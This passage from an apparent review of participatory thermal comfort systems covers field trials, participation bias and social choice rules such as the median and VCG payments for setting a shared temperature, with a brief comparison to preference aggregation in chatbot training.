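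The software checks that the air has roughly reached the current setpoint before changing it, so that corrections don't pile up while the room is still warming. It then sends the new setpoint over BACnet, a standard communication protocol for building equipment, and the damper and heating coil adjust.

E's influence depends on who else has voted that day. If nobody else had, the average would be E's −2 and the correction would be five times as large. The average leaves out occupants who have not yet voted that day, rather than counting them as neutral.

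Comfy responds to each click separately. A request for cooling brings two minutes of strong airflow, then eight minutes of weaker airflow, after which the building's usual controls take over. If someone else in the same space asks for warmth during that time, the cooling stops, so the latest request overrides the earlier one. Comfy also uses the clicks to learn a schedule of setpoints for each part of the day.

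Staff make most of the decisions in TherMOOstat, a campus-wide app at the University of California, Davis. Users choose Hot, Warm, Perfect, Chilly or Cold. Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* that a small team compares the votes with data from the building's equipment and may then change a setpoint or send a technician. When people in one zone kept sending opposite votes, staff told them about each other and suggested ways to adapt.

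An apparent disagreement between occupants is sometimes caused by a fault. In one case, people in a warm room and in the cold room next door both complained. Staff found that a closed vent in the warm room was pushing extra air into neighbouring rooms. They adjusted the vents, and both groups were happier. Averaging the two rooms' votes would have suggested that nothing was wrong.

### Models of one person's comfort

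People soon tire of voting, so some researchers use each person's past votes to predict what that person would say now. Lam and colleagues' model compares the heat a body produces with the heat it loses. Users enter their age, sex, height and weight once, and a formula estimates how much heat they produce when they walk in and how this falls as they sit. The model uses outdoor temperature to estimate clothing, since people dress more lightly on hot days. The formula cannot estimate how strongly a person responds to activity, how warm they feel once settled, or how many minutes they take to settle, so the model infers these from their votes.

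Thirteen office workers in Hong Kong tested the model. For three days they voted every five minutes after arriving, at setpoints from 20 to 25 °C. Over the next two days, the predictions matched their votes between 67% and 78% of the time, depending on body type, and were never off by more than one point. That is far better than Fanger's model did in the international database, but the personal model had an easier test because it predicted votes from the same people, in the same office and the same week, as the earlier votes.

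To choose a setpoint for a group, the software finds the temperature with the least total predicted discomfort. It then checks whether at least 80% of the group would be within one point of neutral. If not, it removes the person whose favourite temperature is furthest away and repeats the calculation for the rest. Because the 80% target then applies only to those who remain, the software can meet it by excluding people who would be uncomfortable. If it had to remove someone from the floor with five occupants, E would be first. Lam and colleagues' participants worried less about privacy than about being left out of the decision.

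### What the field trials found

Two more deployments lasted much longer than most trials. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) gave people in a computer science building at the University of California, San Diego, a web page where they could move their office's setpoint by up to 3 °F (1.7 °C) either way. People who shared a zone had to settle conflicts among themselves. *TherMOOstat* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2016) analysed the first 18 months of votes at Davis.

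| System | Building and people | Duration | Comfort | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermovote (Erickson and Cerpa) | Office and laboratory areas in one university building; 39 people | Five weeks; five months in one laboratory | Satisfied or somewhat satisfied: from 25% to 100% in the office, from 0% to 80% in the laboratory | 10.1% less than on similar past days |
| Personal models (Lam and colleagues) | One shared office in Hong Kong; 13 people | Two working weeks | Votes within one point of neutral: from about 55% to 89% | 18% less, calculated from equipment logs |
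| Genie (Balaji and colleagues) | Five-storey university building; 220 users | 21 months | 4.2 out of 5, against 2.9 with wall thermostats | No significant difference |
| Comfy (Baker and Hoyt) | Offices at 16 sites in the United States and India | About three years | No before-and-after figure | No measured figure |
| TherMOOstat (Sanguinetti and colleagues) | 183 buildings on one campus; 4,471 identified users | 18 months | No campus-wide before-and-after figure | No campus-wide figure |

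The comfort gains are large, but some started from a very low baseline. In Thermovote's first week, nobody in the office reported feeling neutral and 75% were dissatisfied, so almost any attention to the heating would have helped. The samples were also small: the office percentages seem to come from about a dozen people, and the 100% figure comes from three weeks in winter.

Lam and colleagues also ran a trial with 87 students in a lecture theatre. They kept the setpoint at 21.5 °C for the first hour and let their model choose it for the second. At best, about 40% of the students were comfortable in the first hour, compared with roughly 90% or more in the second. But the students had walked in from 31 °C heat before the first hour and had been sitting indoors before the second. By the model's logic, that difference would change how warm they felt.

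Genie provides the longest comparison. Its comfort scores come from a survey at the end, in which 32 people had to remember what the wall thermostats were like. The energy figures compare offices that used Genie with offices in the same building that had only thermostats. Genie offices used 3.4% more energy overall and 31.6% more at weekends, when Genie made it easier to switch on the air conditioning, but neither difference was statistically significant. Occupants chose whether to register, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

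The larger savings are less certain. Lam and colleagues calculated their 18% by assuming that operating conditions were the same in both weeks, and it covers only the units that deliver air to the rooms. Their 23.1% for a whole year across a university comes from a simulation. The 22% that Balaji and colleagues quote for Comfy comes from the vendor's own case study. At Davis, a prototype that changed setpoints automatically saved up to 30% in one small office building, but Sanguinetti and colleagues call that result preliminary. None of these evaluations is fully independent, since the academic teams also tested systems they had built themselves.

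Following comfort votes can save energy when a building is heated or cooled more than its occupants want. The Hong Kong office was too cold in summer, and raising the setpoint by an average of 1.75 °C improved comfort and reduced cooling. In Merced in winter, the votes made the office about 1.2 °C warmer and the laboratory about 1.8 °C cooler. At Davis, 55% of votes were "Cold" or "Chilly" and 27% were "Hot" or "Warm". The share of cold votes was higher in warm weather, which suggests that the campus was overcooling its buildings. Where people want more heating or cooling than they get, following their votes would use more energy.

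Some of the gain in satisfaction may also come from being asked. Sanguinetti and colleagues randomly varied the order of two questions in the TherMOOstat app. People who first voted on how their room felt then reported greater satisfaction with temperatures on campus than people who rated their satisfaction first. The effect barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), but nothing about the heating had changed between the two questions. One student's votes about a hot classroom also became more positive after staff answered by email, although the room's temperature stayed the same. Collecting votes without acting on them could therefore raise a building's satisfaction scores for a while.

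The 2026 review by Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues suggests that evidence from shared rooms is still limited. They found 43 studies, up to March 2026, of controls that handle at least two kinds of comfort, such as temperature and light. Only 11 had tested the controls in real buildings. Fourteen involved real occupants, mostly in offices for one person, and the largest shared office they list had 12 occupants. The older trials were similarly small, although the review leaves out studies of temperature alone and was not designed to measure turnout. It also confirms that predicting comfort is easier than acting on it, since no study had put a model of how different kinds of comfort affect each other into a controller that coordinated several building services.

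### Who votes

People vote mainly when they are uncomfortable. In a survey of 46 TherMOOstat users, 98% said they voted when uncomfortable and 13% when comfortable. The survey deliberately included many frequent voters, so it is weak evidence about people who tried the app once. At San Diego, only 106 of Genie's 220 users sent a comment on their comfort, usually when they were extremely uncomfortable, and 36 did so only once.

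Votes therefore tend to make a building look worse than it is. In the main Danish trial of TiAQ, about 60% of votes on a typical day were "Fine", while about 80% of questionnaire respondents were satisfied with the temperature. The two figures are not quite comparable, since votes record how people feel at the moment and the questionnaires recorded their general opinion. The gap was probably narrowed by placing the panels near the entrances, where people often pressed a button simply because they were walking past.

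Participation usually fades. In that trial, in offices where about 110 people worked, the share of questionnaire respondents who voted every day fell from 25% to about 6% over the months. Success may explain some declines, since comfortable people have less to report. Erickson and Cerpa give this explanation for Thermovote, where votes fell as the temperature settled. It cannot explain the decline in Denmark, because TiAQ did not control the heating. *Occupants’ Interaction With an Occupant Voting System* points to the novelty wearing off and perhaps to disappointment that nothing happened. A TherMOOstat user made the same complaint: "don't ask for opinions on things you aren't willing to fix."

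As voting declined, "Fine" votes on TiAQ dropped sharply, while most kinds of complaint continued at about the same rate. An operator who watched only the percentage of votes that were complaints could wrongly conclude that the office was getting worse, when contented people had lost interest in voting.

Short trials overstate how many votes a controller will receive. Studies of voting systems collected more than three votes per person per day when they lasted under 30 days, but fewer than about 0.1 when they ran for over 100 days. *Occupant thermal feedback for improved efficiency in university buildings* (Pritoni, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) reports over 10,000 submissions in one year at Davis. The fuller count by Sanguinetti and colleagues is 10,315 votes in 18 months, or about 6,900 a year. The 2,684 rooms averaged fewer than four votes each over those 18 months. About 9% of students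 and 1% of staff voted, and most voters did so only once.

The interface affects who takes part. TherMOOstat began as a small panel on the university's web portal, where only 4% of users were staff. When the team added a mobile web app, staff made up 42% of its users. People voting through the app also reported feeling colder, on average, than people voting through the portal. The choice of interface could therefore change how much heat people on campus appeared to want.

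*Comparing tangible and graphical interface of occupant voting system* (Sheik Khan, Breum and Kolarik, 2021) compared TiAQ's buttons with a phone version in a Danish office. Fourteen people took part over four weeks. In the first week, half used only the buttons and half only the phone, and in the second they swapped. The number of votes did not differ significantly between the two. After a week's break, everyone could choose, and they cast significantly more votes on the buttons, which they found easier to reach. All 14 were volunteers who had used TiAQ before, so the trial shows what willing voters find convenient but not what would persuade other people to start voting.

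Privacy fears, as well as inconvenience, can also put people off a phone app. Sheik Khan and colleagues describe an earlier office trial in which only four participants installed the app. Most would not put it on their own phones because they feared that their employer could link votes to names and use them to judge performance. Wall buttons avoid that problem, and even a night cleaner without a login can press them, but nobody can tell how many people did. One person in Denmark pressed TiAQ's buttons 24 times in a row to complain of warm, stuffy air, and someone at a university in Pittsburgh pressed 26 times across all five buttons. Thermovote prevents such repetition by counting one vote per person, but it has to identify voters, and people can still exaggerate how cold they are to give their votes more weight.

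### What a silent occupant wants

Every system needs a rule for when people don't vote. Thermovote counts silent people as neutral if they have already voted that day. Comfy gradually allows a wider range of temperatures where few requests arrive, which saves energy if the room is empty or its occupants are content. Lam and colleagues replace the missing vote with a prediction from the person's own model.

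These choices can matter more than the votes. When E voted −2 and the others were silent, counting the silent occupants as neutral gave an average of −0.4 and raised the setpoint by 1.4 °C. Ignoring them would have given an average of −2 and a rise of 7 °C. If all five had voted, with A and B slightly warm, C neutral and D slightly cool, the average would have been −0.2 and the setpoint would have risen by 0.7 °C. Treating silence as neutral is much better than ignoring it, but in this case it still produced twice the correction that a full vote would have.

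People may also stay silent when they are uncomfortable. Before Thermovote, 75% of the office staff surveyed were dissatisfied, but only 56% of occupants had contacted the facilities department about the temperature in the previous year. Fewer than half of those who did were satisfied with the result, so those who didn't may have seen little point in trying. Sanguinetti and colleagues point out that when no one votes, software cannot tell whether the building is empty, its occupants are comfortable, or they have stopped using the app.

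An operator should not assume that a silent occupant wants the present temperature. If the person is in the room, can vote easily and privately, and has seen votes make a difference, silence is weak evidence that they find the temperature acceptable, but no evidence that they would object to a change. If they have no access to the system, or have given up on it, their silence is no evidence of what they want. Sending everyone a short questionnaire a few times a year would help the operator find out, although people can ignore questionnaires too. In the main Danish trial, between 27% and 47% of people answered each one.

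### Voting in front of colleagues

Most voting systems collect reports for a controller or an operator. *ThermoKiosk* (Clear, Mitchell Finnigan and colleagues, 2018) describes one meant to get occupants to talk to each other instead. The researchers installed it in an open-plan university office in the United Kingdom, where 26 people had been complaining of heat and cold for over a year. The occupants controlled the heating and cooling from two wall panels and often reversed each other's changes. The researchers placed four boxes around the room, with buttons labelled with phrases such as "I'm a bit cold", and mounted a screen above each wall panel to show everyone's votes from the past hour.

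People pressed the buttons 629 times in three weeks. In interviews with 14 of them, several described a better atmosphere. Colleagues who saw someone press a button would ask how they felt, and people began to check with others before changing the temperature. The screens also helped people justify a change. One recent arrival, who might otherwise have put up with the heat, could see that someone else was hot too and adjust the air conditioning without starting a discussion.

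The same visibility discouraged some people. One occupant said dominant colleagues used the questions to assert their own preferences, and others became reluctant to press a button for fear of comment. She kept voting partly to make a point: "My temperature is real, just as yours is." Another thought people were toning down their votes to avoid seeming like the one who always complained. People were voting partly to report how warm or cold they felt and partly to argue with colleagues, and a controller that averaged the votes would have mixed the two.

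The building's managers were also puzzled that people had pressed "freezing" 25 times when the room was between 24 and 24.5 °C, well above the official range of 19 to 21 °C. They compared the times of the votes with the temperature records and concluded that people switched on the cooling when the room became too hot, and that others then felt cold as soon as the chilled air reached them. A controller that treated those votes as requests for heat would have warmed a room that was already hot.

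Understanding the problem did not solve it. The maintenance officer thought that people who controlled their own heating had no reason to be uncomfortable. The sustainability manager began to doubt the official temperature range, but said the department could not change the temperature for one person's complaint. The manager also did not know how many complaints would be enough to justify a change. No standard or instruction specified whether anyone should act if 70% of the votes in an hour were for "boiling".

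## Rules for combining votes into one temperature

The managers of that office had hundreds of votes but no rule for acting on them. An aggregation rule turns many people's reports into one setting. On the floor with five occupants, whose favourite temperatures are 20, 21, 22, 24 and 25 °C, three simple rules give different settings. The mean is 22.4 °C, the median (the middle report) is 22 °C, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports is 22.5 °C.

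Each rule minimises a different measure of discomfort. The table shows how far each setting is from the five preferred temperatures. One person-degree is one person being one degree Celsius away from their preferred temperature.

| Rule | Setting | Total distance (person-degrees) | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 22.0 °C | 8.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 °C |
| Mean | 22.4 °C | 8.4 | 17.2 | 2.6 °C |
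| Midpoint | 22.5 °C | 8.5 | 17.25 | 2.5 °C |

The median has the smallest total distance because any move away from it takes the setting further from three people and closer to only two. The mean has the smallest total squared distance because the gaps above it and the gaps below it each add up to 4.2 °C. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one person four degrees from their favourite counts as much as sixteen people one degree from theirs. The midpoint keeps the largest distance as small as possible. It depends only on A and E, so the other three could vote for any temperature between 20 and 25 °C without changing it.

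The best measure depends on how discomfort grows with distance from a person's preferred temperature. If each degree adds the same discomfort, it is best to minimise total distance. Fanger's formula suggests that the second degree adds more than the first, because near neutral the share of dissatisfied people rises faster with each step away. That favours the mean. The three settings differ by only half a degree here, but the rules differ much more when people stop reporting honestly.

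### Exaggerated reports

Suppose E enters 28 °C instead of 25 °C. The mean rises from 22.4 to 23.0 °C, which brings the room 0.6 °C closer to what E wants. The midpoint rises from 22.5 to 24 °C, a gain of 1.5 °C for E. The median stays at 22 °C.

The others can exaggerate too. Under the mean, A and B would enter 18 °C, the lowest figure the app accepts, and D and E would enter 28 °C. C could then get exactly 22 °C by entering 18 °C. Nobody could then gain by changing their figure, but all five figures would be false. The result would also depend on the app's limits. If the app accepted figures up to 30 °C, D and E would enter 30 °C and the mean would be 22.8 °C, even though nobody's preferences had changed. People could exaggerate in the same way under Thermovote, which averages sensation votes.

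The median is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. E's favourite, 25 °C, is above the median of 22 °C. If E enters any figure of 22 °C or more, the median stays at 22 °C. If E enters a lower figure, the median moves further from 25 °C. So no false report helps E, and the same argument applies to D. It applies in reverse to A and B, whose favourites are below the median, and C already has the ideal temperature. The argument works whatever the others enter, so nobody needs to guess how their colleagues will vote.

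The median also limits the effect of some honest mistakes, which matters because people typically misjudge their own comfortable temperature by about 2 °C. It is sensitive to errors near the middle of the group but not at the ends. If E enters 28 °C by mistake, the median doesn't change, but if C mistakenly enters 20 °C, it falls to 21 °C.

### Why the median escapes two impossibility theorems

Two famous theorems seem to rule out a method as good as this. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn individuals' rankings into a ranking for the group. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) summarises his conditions. The rule has to work for any rankings people might hold. The group's ranking has to be consistent, so if it places 20 °C above 22 °C and 22 °C above 25 °C, it must place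 20 °C above 25 °C. If everyone prefers 20 °C to 22 °C, the group must too. Finally, the group's order of 20 °C and 22 °C must depend only on how people order those two, whatever they think of 25 °C. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that the group prefers one option to another whenever one particular person does.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Imagine three people with these rankings:

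- One prefers 20 °C, then 22 °C, then 25 °C.
- One prefers 22 °C, then 25 °C, then 20 °C.
- One prefers 25 °C, then 20 °C, then 22 °C.

Two of the three voters prefer 20 °C to 22 °C, two prefer 22 °C to 25 °C, and two prefer 25 °C to 20 °C. Whichever of these temperatures is set, a majority would vote to change it.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers every rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

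Both theorems assume that people may rank the options in any order. Starr and Kravitz (2009) note in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that dropping any one of Arrow's conditions makes a rule possible. For temperature, there is reason to drop this one, because people usually have single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have one favourite setting and like others less the further they are from it on either side. A, whose favourite is 20 °C, might mind being too warm much more than being too cold and still have single-peaked preferences, but would not prefer 25 °C to 22 °C. In the voting example, only the third person breaks this pattern, by preferring both 25 °C and 20 °C to the setting between them.

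In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the voting cycle cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, because the median favourite beats every other option. On the five-person floor, A, B and C would all vote for 22 °C against anything warmer, and C, D and E would all vote for it against anything cooler. Black was also the first to show that the median is strategy-proof, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023).

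Hervé Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) identifies which other rules share this property, among rules in which people report only their favourite setting. If such a rule is strategy-proof, treats everyone's report alike, and never chooses a setting when another would suit someone better and nobody worse, it must be the median of people's reports and some fixed extra ballots, with fewer extra ballots than people. This excludes the mean and the midpoint.

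### Extra ballots for the owner

The extra ballots let an owner openly influence the temperature. Suppose the owner wants to save energy in summer and casts two fixed ballots at 26 °C. The seven figures are then 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 26 and 26, and the median is 24 °C. The rule remains strategy-proof because the extra ballots work like fixed votes from two more occupants. E still gains nothing by entering 28 °C, nor does A by entering 18 °C.

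The owner now has two ballots against five, and anyone can read this on a notice by the door. The owner's ballots raise the total distance from people's favourite temperatures from 8 to 10 person-degrees, with A, B and C worse off and D and E better off. In winter, the owner might put the two ballots at 20 °C instead, which would lower the median to 21 °C and leave D and E worse off. Past results don't affect the vote, so the rule does nothing for a person who loses every day.

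Moulin's limit on the number of ballots protects the occupants. With four ballots at 26 °C, the setting would be 25 °C, which is E's favourite. With six, it would be 26 °C whatever the occupants entered, even though all five would prefer 25 °C.

The owner also has to cast the ballots before seeing the reports. Suppose the owner wants to save energy only when necessary, and so adds the two ballots only when the occupants' own median is below 23 °C. If C honestly enters 22 °C, the owner adds them and the room goes to 24 °C. If C enters 23 °C instead, the owner adds nothing and the room goes to 23 °C, which C prefers, so C has a reason to lie.

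### Balancing complaints

Occupants can reach the median by saying only whether they are too hot or too cold, without naming a temperature. At 22 °C, A and B are too hot, D and E are too cold, and C is content. At 23 °C, three people are too hot and two too cold, and at 21.5 °C, two are too hot and three too cold. Only 22 °C gives equal numbers on each side. Each complaint counts once, however strongly a person feels, so this method gives the median, while averaging people's sensations does not.

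*Humans-in-the-Building* (Wang, Tang and Schenato, 2024) describes a controller that sets the temperature from occupants' votes. Each person has a remote control with buttons for cold, hot and comfortable. A "cold" counts as +1 and a "hot" as −1, and the controller looks for temperatures at which the sum is zero. The paper assumes that everyone tolerates temperatures somewhat above or below their ideal, so the sum may be zero across a range of temperatures. The controller then picks the one closest to the outdoor temperature, which uses the least energy.

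This way of saving energy penalises people for being tolerant. If all five occupants accept anything within 3 °C of their favourite, nobody complains between 22 and 23 °C, and in hot weather the controller chooses 23 °C. If A starts complaining at 2 °C from the ideal instead, the only balanced setting is 22 °C, so A gets a room one degree cooler by seeming fussier. The simulation by Wang and colleagues also suggests this. It had four imaginary users with ideals between 17 and 20 °C. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-off user's discomfort was 0.26 when everyone tolerated 1.5 °C and about 0.69 when everyone tolerated 3 °C, because the controller used the wider range to save energy. They have not tested the design with real people, who might soon learn how the buttons affect the temperature.

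### Where the median fails

The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose E has arthritis, and each degree away from 25 °C causes E four times as much discomfort as a degree causes anyone else. At 22 °C, the total discomfort is 17 units. At 24 °C it would be only 13, but the median stays at 22 °C. Asking people how much they care would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, unless the building tied payments to their answers.

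Simple votes do not measure how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on combining people's judgements of AI systems, which faces the same problem. An even split between 22 and 24 °C could mean that nobody much minds, or that half the floor will be miserable either way. If each person makes only one comparison, the two cases produce identical data. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about people's preferences. The time people take to answer can also help.

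The median can also do badly when the thermostat offers only a few presets. Suppose a hall has presets of 20 and 24 °C, and 51 people would like 21.9 °C while 49 would like 24 °C. The 51 vote for 20 °C because it is slightly closer, and win. The distances between the setting and each person's ideal temperature then add up to 293 person-degrees, compared with 107 at 24 °C. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) uses the temperature of an air-conditioned room as an example. It proves that the median's total is never more than three times the smallest possible, and that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee better without payments or chance. A rule that picks one person's vote at random, favouring votes near the middle, guarantees an average total of at most twice the smallest possible, but few occupants would accept a thermostat that worked by lottery.

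Combining votes on two linked settings is harder still, because taking a separate median for each is safe only if people's wishes about one do not depend on the other. Suppose the app also asks for a fan speed. D would accept a noisy fan at 24 °C for the breeze, but at 22 °C D is already cool and wants quiet. D honestly enters 24 °C and a fast fan. The median temperature is 22 °C, and if the others are evenly split about the fan, D's vote sets it to fast. D ends up cold and annoyed, and would have done better to ask for a slow fan.

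Majority voting also has no guaranteed winner in these cases. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's result does not extend to choices with more than one dimension. It gives conditions under which the average voter's favourite is still stable, but only if a change needs a 64% majority.

If C goes home, the remaining favourites are 20, 21, 24 and 25 °C, and every setting from 21 to 24 °C gives the same total distance. Software often averages the two middle figures, which here gives 22.5 °C. That rule is not strategy-proof, because D can enter 28 °C, which makes E's 25 °C one of the middle figures and raises the setting to 23 °C. Always taking the lower middle figure, or always the higher, is strategy-proof. An operator who wants to save energy could choose the higher one in summer and the lower one in winter, as long as the choice is fixed in advance.

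The owner's extra ballots should grow and shrink in proportion to the number of people present. If the owner always has two ballots at 26 °C, they outvote a night cleaner who likes 20 °C and is the only person on the floor on a summer evening. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) examines rules for groups of changing size, including the condition that two groups that separately choose the same setting would also choose it together. Among strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike, this requires the outcome to depend on the proportions of people voting each way and not on their number. If the owner has two ballots when five people are present, that means four for ten people and less than half a ballot for the cleaner alone, who would then get 20 °C.

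Finally, some people's preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose E may switch on a desk heater whenever the room is at 21 °C or below. E likes 25 °C best, but prefers 21 °C with a heater to 22 °C without one. By entering 18 °C, E lowers the median from 22 to 21 °C and can use the heater. The heater rule therefore makes the vote open to manipulation. An operator who adopts the median should look for similar thresholds, such as a policy of sending people home when the office gets too cold.

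### Learning from what people do

Software might avoid these problems by watching what people do instead of asking them. AI safety researchers study a related situation called an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a machine that serves several people at once. Each person acts first. The machine uses those actions to infer what each of them wants, then does whatever gives them the greatest total benefit.

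A person who is the only one a machine serves wants it to understand them correctly, but when it serves several people, each has a reason to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues tested a common method of learning from demonstrations in a small grid world with two simulated people. One of them could steer the machine towards their own goals by acting as if they liked something more than they did. A computer could find the best misleading behaviour quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard's later extension of his theorem to rules that use chance also covers these machines.

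People have no reason to mislead the machine if acting against their own preferences would lose them more than they could gain from its later choice. Suppose each person's benefit from any outcome is a whole number no greater than M, and let β be the weight people give to the direct results of their own actions, relative to the machine's later choice. Someone who acts against their own preferences loses at least one unit of direct benefit, weighted by β, and can gain at most M from the machine's choice. So if β is greater than M, honesty is always best, whatever rule the machine uses to combine people's wishes. If benefits need not be whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best option and any worse one.

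On the five-person floor, each occupant could have sole control of the thermostat for a few days before the software chose a lasting temperature. Suppose a day at a person's favourite temperature is worth 10 points, and a day at any other temperature loses a point for each whole degree of difference. The general condition would then require more than ten days of demonstration for every day under the software's choice, which is unworkable, but that condition has to cover every possible rule. The requirement is much weaker if the software takes the mean of the five temperatures it observes. For every degree that E overstates, E spends the demonstration a full degree from the temperature E wants, and raises the lasting temperature by only a fifth of a degree. A week of control each would therefore be enough to keep people honest if the software's choice lasted no more than five weeks.

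Those demonstrations would be unpleasant for everyone else. While the occupants took turns at their favourite temperatures, the total distance would average 10.4 person-degrees, compared with 8 at the median. Shorter turns would still discourage lying somewhat. With three people voting on three options, a third of a voter's possible preferences give them some reason to lie when no demonstration is required. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share falls to a ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the result. An earlier paper of the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), shows that very dishonest behaviour becomes a losing strategy if the demonstration phase is long enough.

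A system that learns by watching people choose their favourite settings can still miss a good compromise. Suppose one person values three settings at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle setting has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it. The theory also assumes that people know what they want and act on it. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have applied it only to fairly simple problems.

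### The dispute over social choice in AI

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine people's conflicting judgements. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. Software fits a formula that predicts their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well on it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this hides a collective choice, which developers should make deliberately using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. In the paper's example of manipulation, which resembles the thermostat case, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third, who thinks it deserves 3, enters 0 instead. This lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves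 the median at 6.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible formula, standard training implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. If the options are the five occupants' favourite temperatures and a tie counts as half a win, 22 °C wins with 12.5 points to 12 for 21 °C. Adding 20.1 °C, which is almost the same as 20 °C, changes the scores to 16 for 21 °C and 15.5 for 22 °C, so 21 °C wins although nobody's preferences have changed. Chatbots often produce many near-copies of one answer, so the number of copies can affect what the chatbot learns to prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

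Unlike the ideal formula, a practical one has to score every answer with the same parameters, so once fitted it can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Some newer methods use majority comparisons between answers instead of a single score. They would choose 22 °C in the thermostat example, where a majority prefers it to each alternative.

Raters may also misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that a single dishonest rater can ruin the results of an existing method in the worst case. They also showed that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof method for k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a fifth with five raters. Their method takes medians and is approximately strategy-proof, provided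 that developers can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently. A building meets a similar condition when it can change the temperature without changing the noise.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should fix principles in advance instead of inferring them from data, because rules for combining preferences generally fail even weak requirements when they must cover every possible set of preferences. This objection is weaker for thermostats than for chatbots because temperatures already have an order, while nobody can order all possible answers to a political question so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

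*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even consistent and legitimate preferences can do harm, so an AI needs a non-negotiable minimum standard before anyone combines preferences. A standard negotiated among everyone affected would not be enough, because people with harmful values would negotiate too. Four healthy people on a shared floor might outvote a fifth whose heart condition makes the chosen temperature dangerous, and taking the median vote would not prevent this. However, someone has to set the minimum, and that person's judgement then overrides the vote.

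Even a fair rule can give a bad result if the votes are unrepresentative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a system trained on ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects their preferences, not society's. It adds that some of the newer methods are not yet settled practice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way one would choose a representative citizens' assembly, and having someone speak for small children. They also warn about people who vote more than once by using several accounts.

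There is little reason to train a neural network to combine votes on a single temperature, since the median's resistance to lying can be proved in a paragraph. Some researchers now train neural networks for auctions, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this work and explains why its guarantees against lying are fragile. Developers usually test such a network by searching for profitable lies, and a weak search can miss them. A lie that fails on the training data may also succeed when conditions change.

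Conitzer and colleagues also raise the option of splitting a group that disagrees strongly and using several AI systems instead of one. They compare this to friends who go to different restaurants. For a thermostat, it means rearranging desks or equipment so that people with similar tastes share a zone. If A, B and C had one zone at 21 °C and D and E had another at 24 °C, the total distance would fall from 8 person-degrees to 3, a bigger improvement than any change of voting rule could make.

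## Paying people to accept a setting they dislike

On a floor that cannot be divided into smaller zones, the median rule keeps the room at 22 °C even if arthritis makes each degree of cold four times as uncomfortable for E as for anyone else. Asking people how strongly they feel gives them an incentive to exaggerate, but charging them for their influence can remove that incentive.

The best-known way to do this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who worked on it separately in the 1960s and 1970s. Everyone reports what each possible setting is worth to them in money, and the software picks the setting with the greatest total. It then charges each person for the loss that their report causes to everyone else:

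payment by person i = max over x of Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*)

Here vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for setting x, x* is the chosen setting, and both sums cover everyone except person i. The first term is the best total the others could have had without i, and the second is the total they actually get.

Suppose it is winter, and each unit of discomfort in the arthritis example is worth 50 cents a day. Moving from 22 to 24 °C would cost A, B and C $1 each, and would be worth $1 to D and $4 to E. The gains exceed the losses by $2, so 24 °C wins although three of the five people oppose it. The other four would together have been $2 better off at 22 °C, so E pays $2. Nobody else pays, because 24 °C would still win if any one of them were left out.

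E pays $2 for comfort worth $4, and that price depends only on what the others report. E would get the same temperature at the same price by reporting any figure above $2, but the room would stay at 22 °C if E reported less than $2. If the warmer room were worth only $1.50 to E, E could still get it by claiming $4, but would pay $2 and lose 50 cents. A could block the change by claiming a loss of more than $3, but would then pay $3 to avoid $1 of discomfort.

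The same reasoning works for any set of values. E's benefit minus E's payment equals the group's total value minus an amount that E cannot influence. E therefore does best when the group's total is as large as possible, and the software can maximise that total only if E tells the truth.

Friends can still cheat together. If D enters $4 instead of $1, 24 °C wins even without E, so E pays nothing. D pays nothing either.

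A, B and C are too warm, and the textbook rule doesn't pass E's $2 on to them as compensation. If the rule split the money equally among them, A could claim a loss of $2 instead of $1. That would raise E's payment to $3 and A's share from 67 cents to $1.

### The building as a sixth participant

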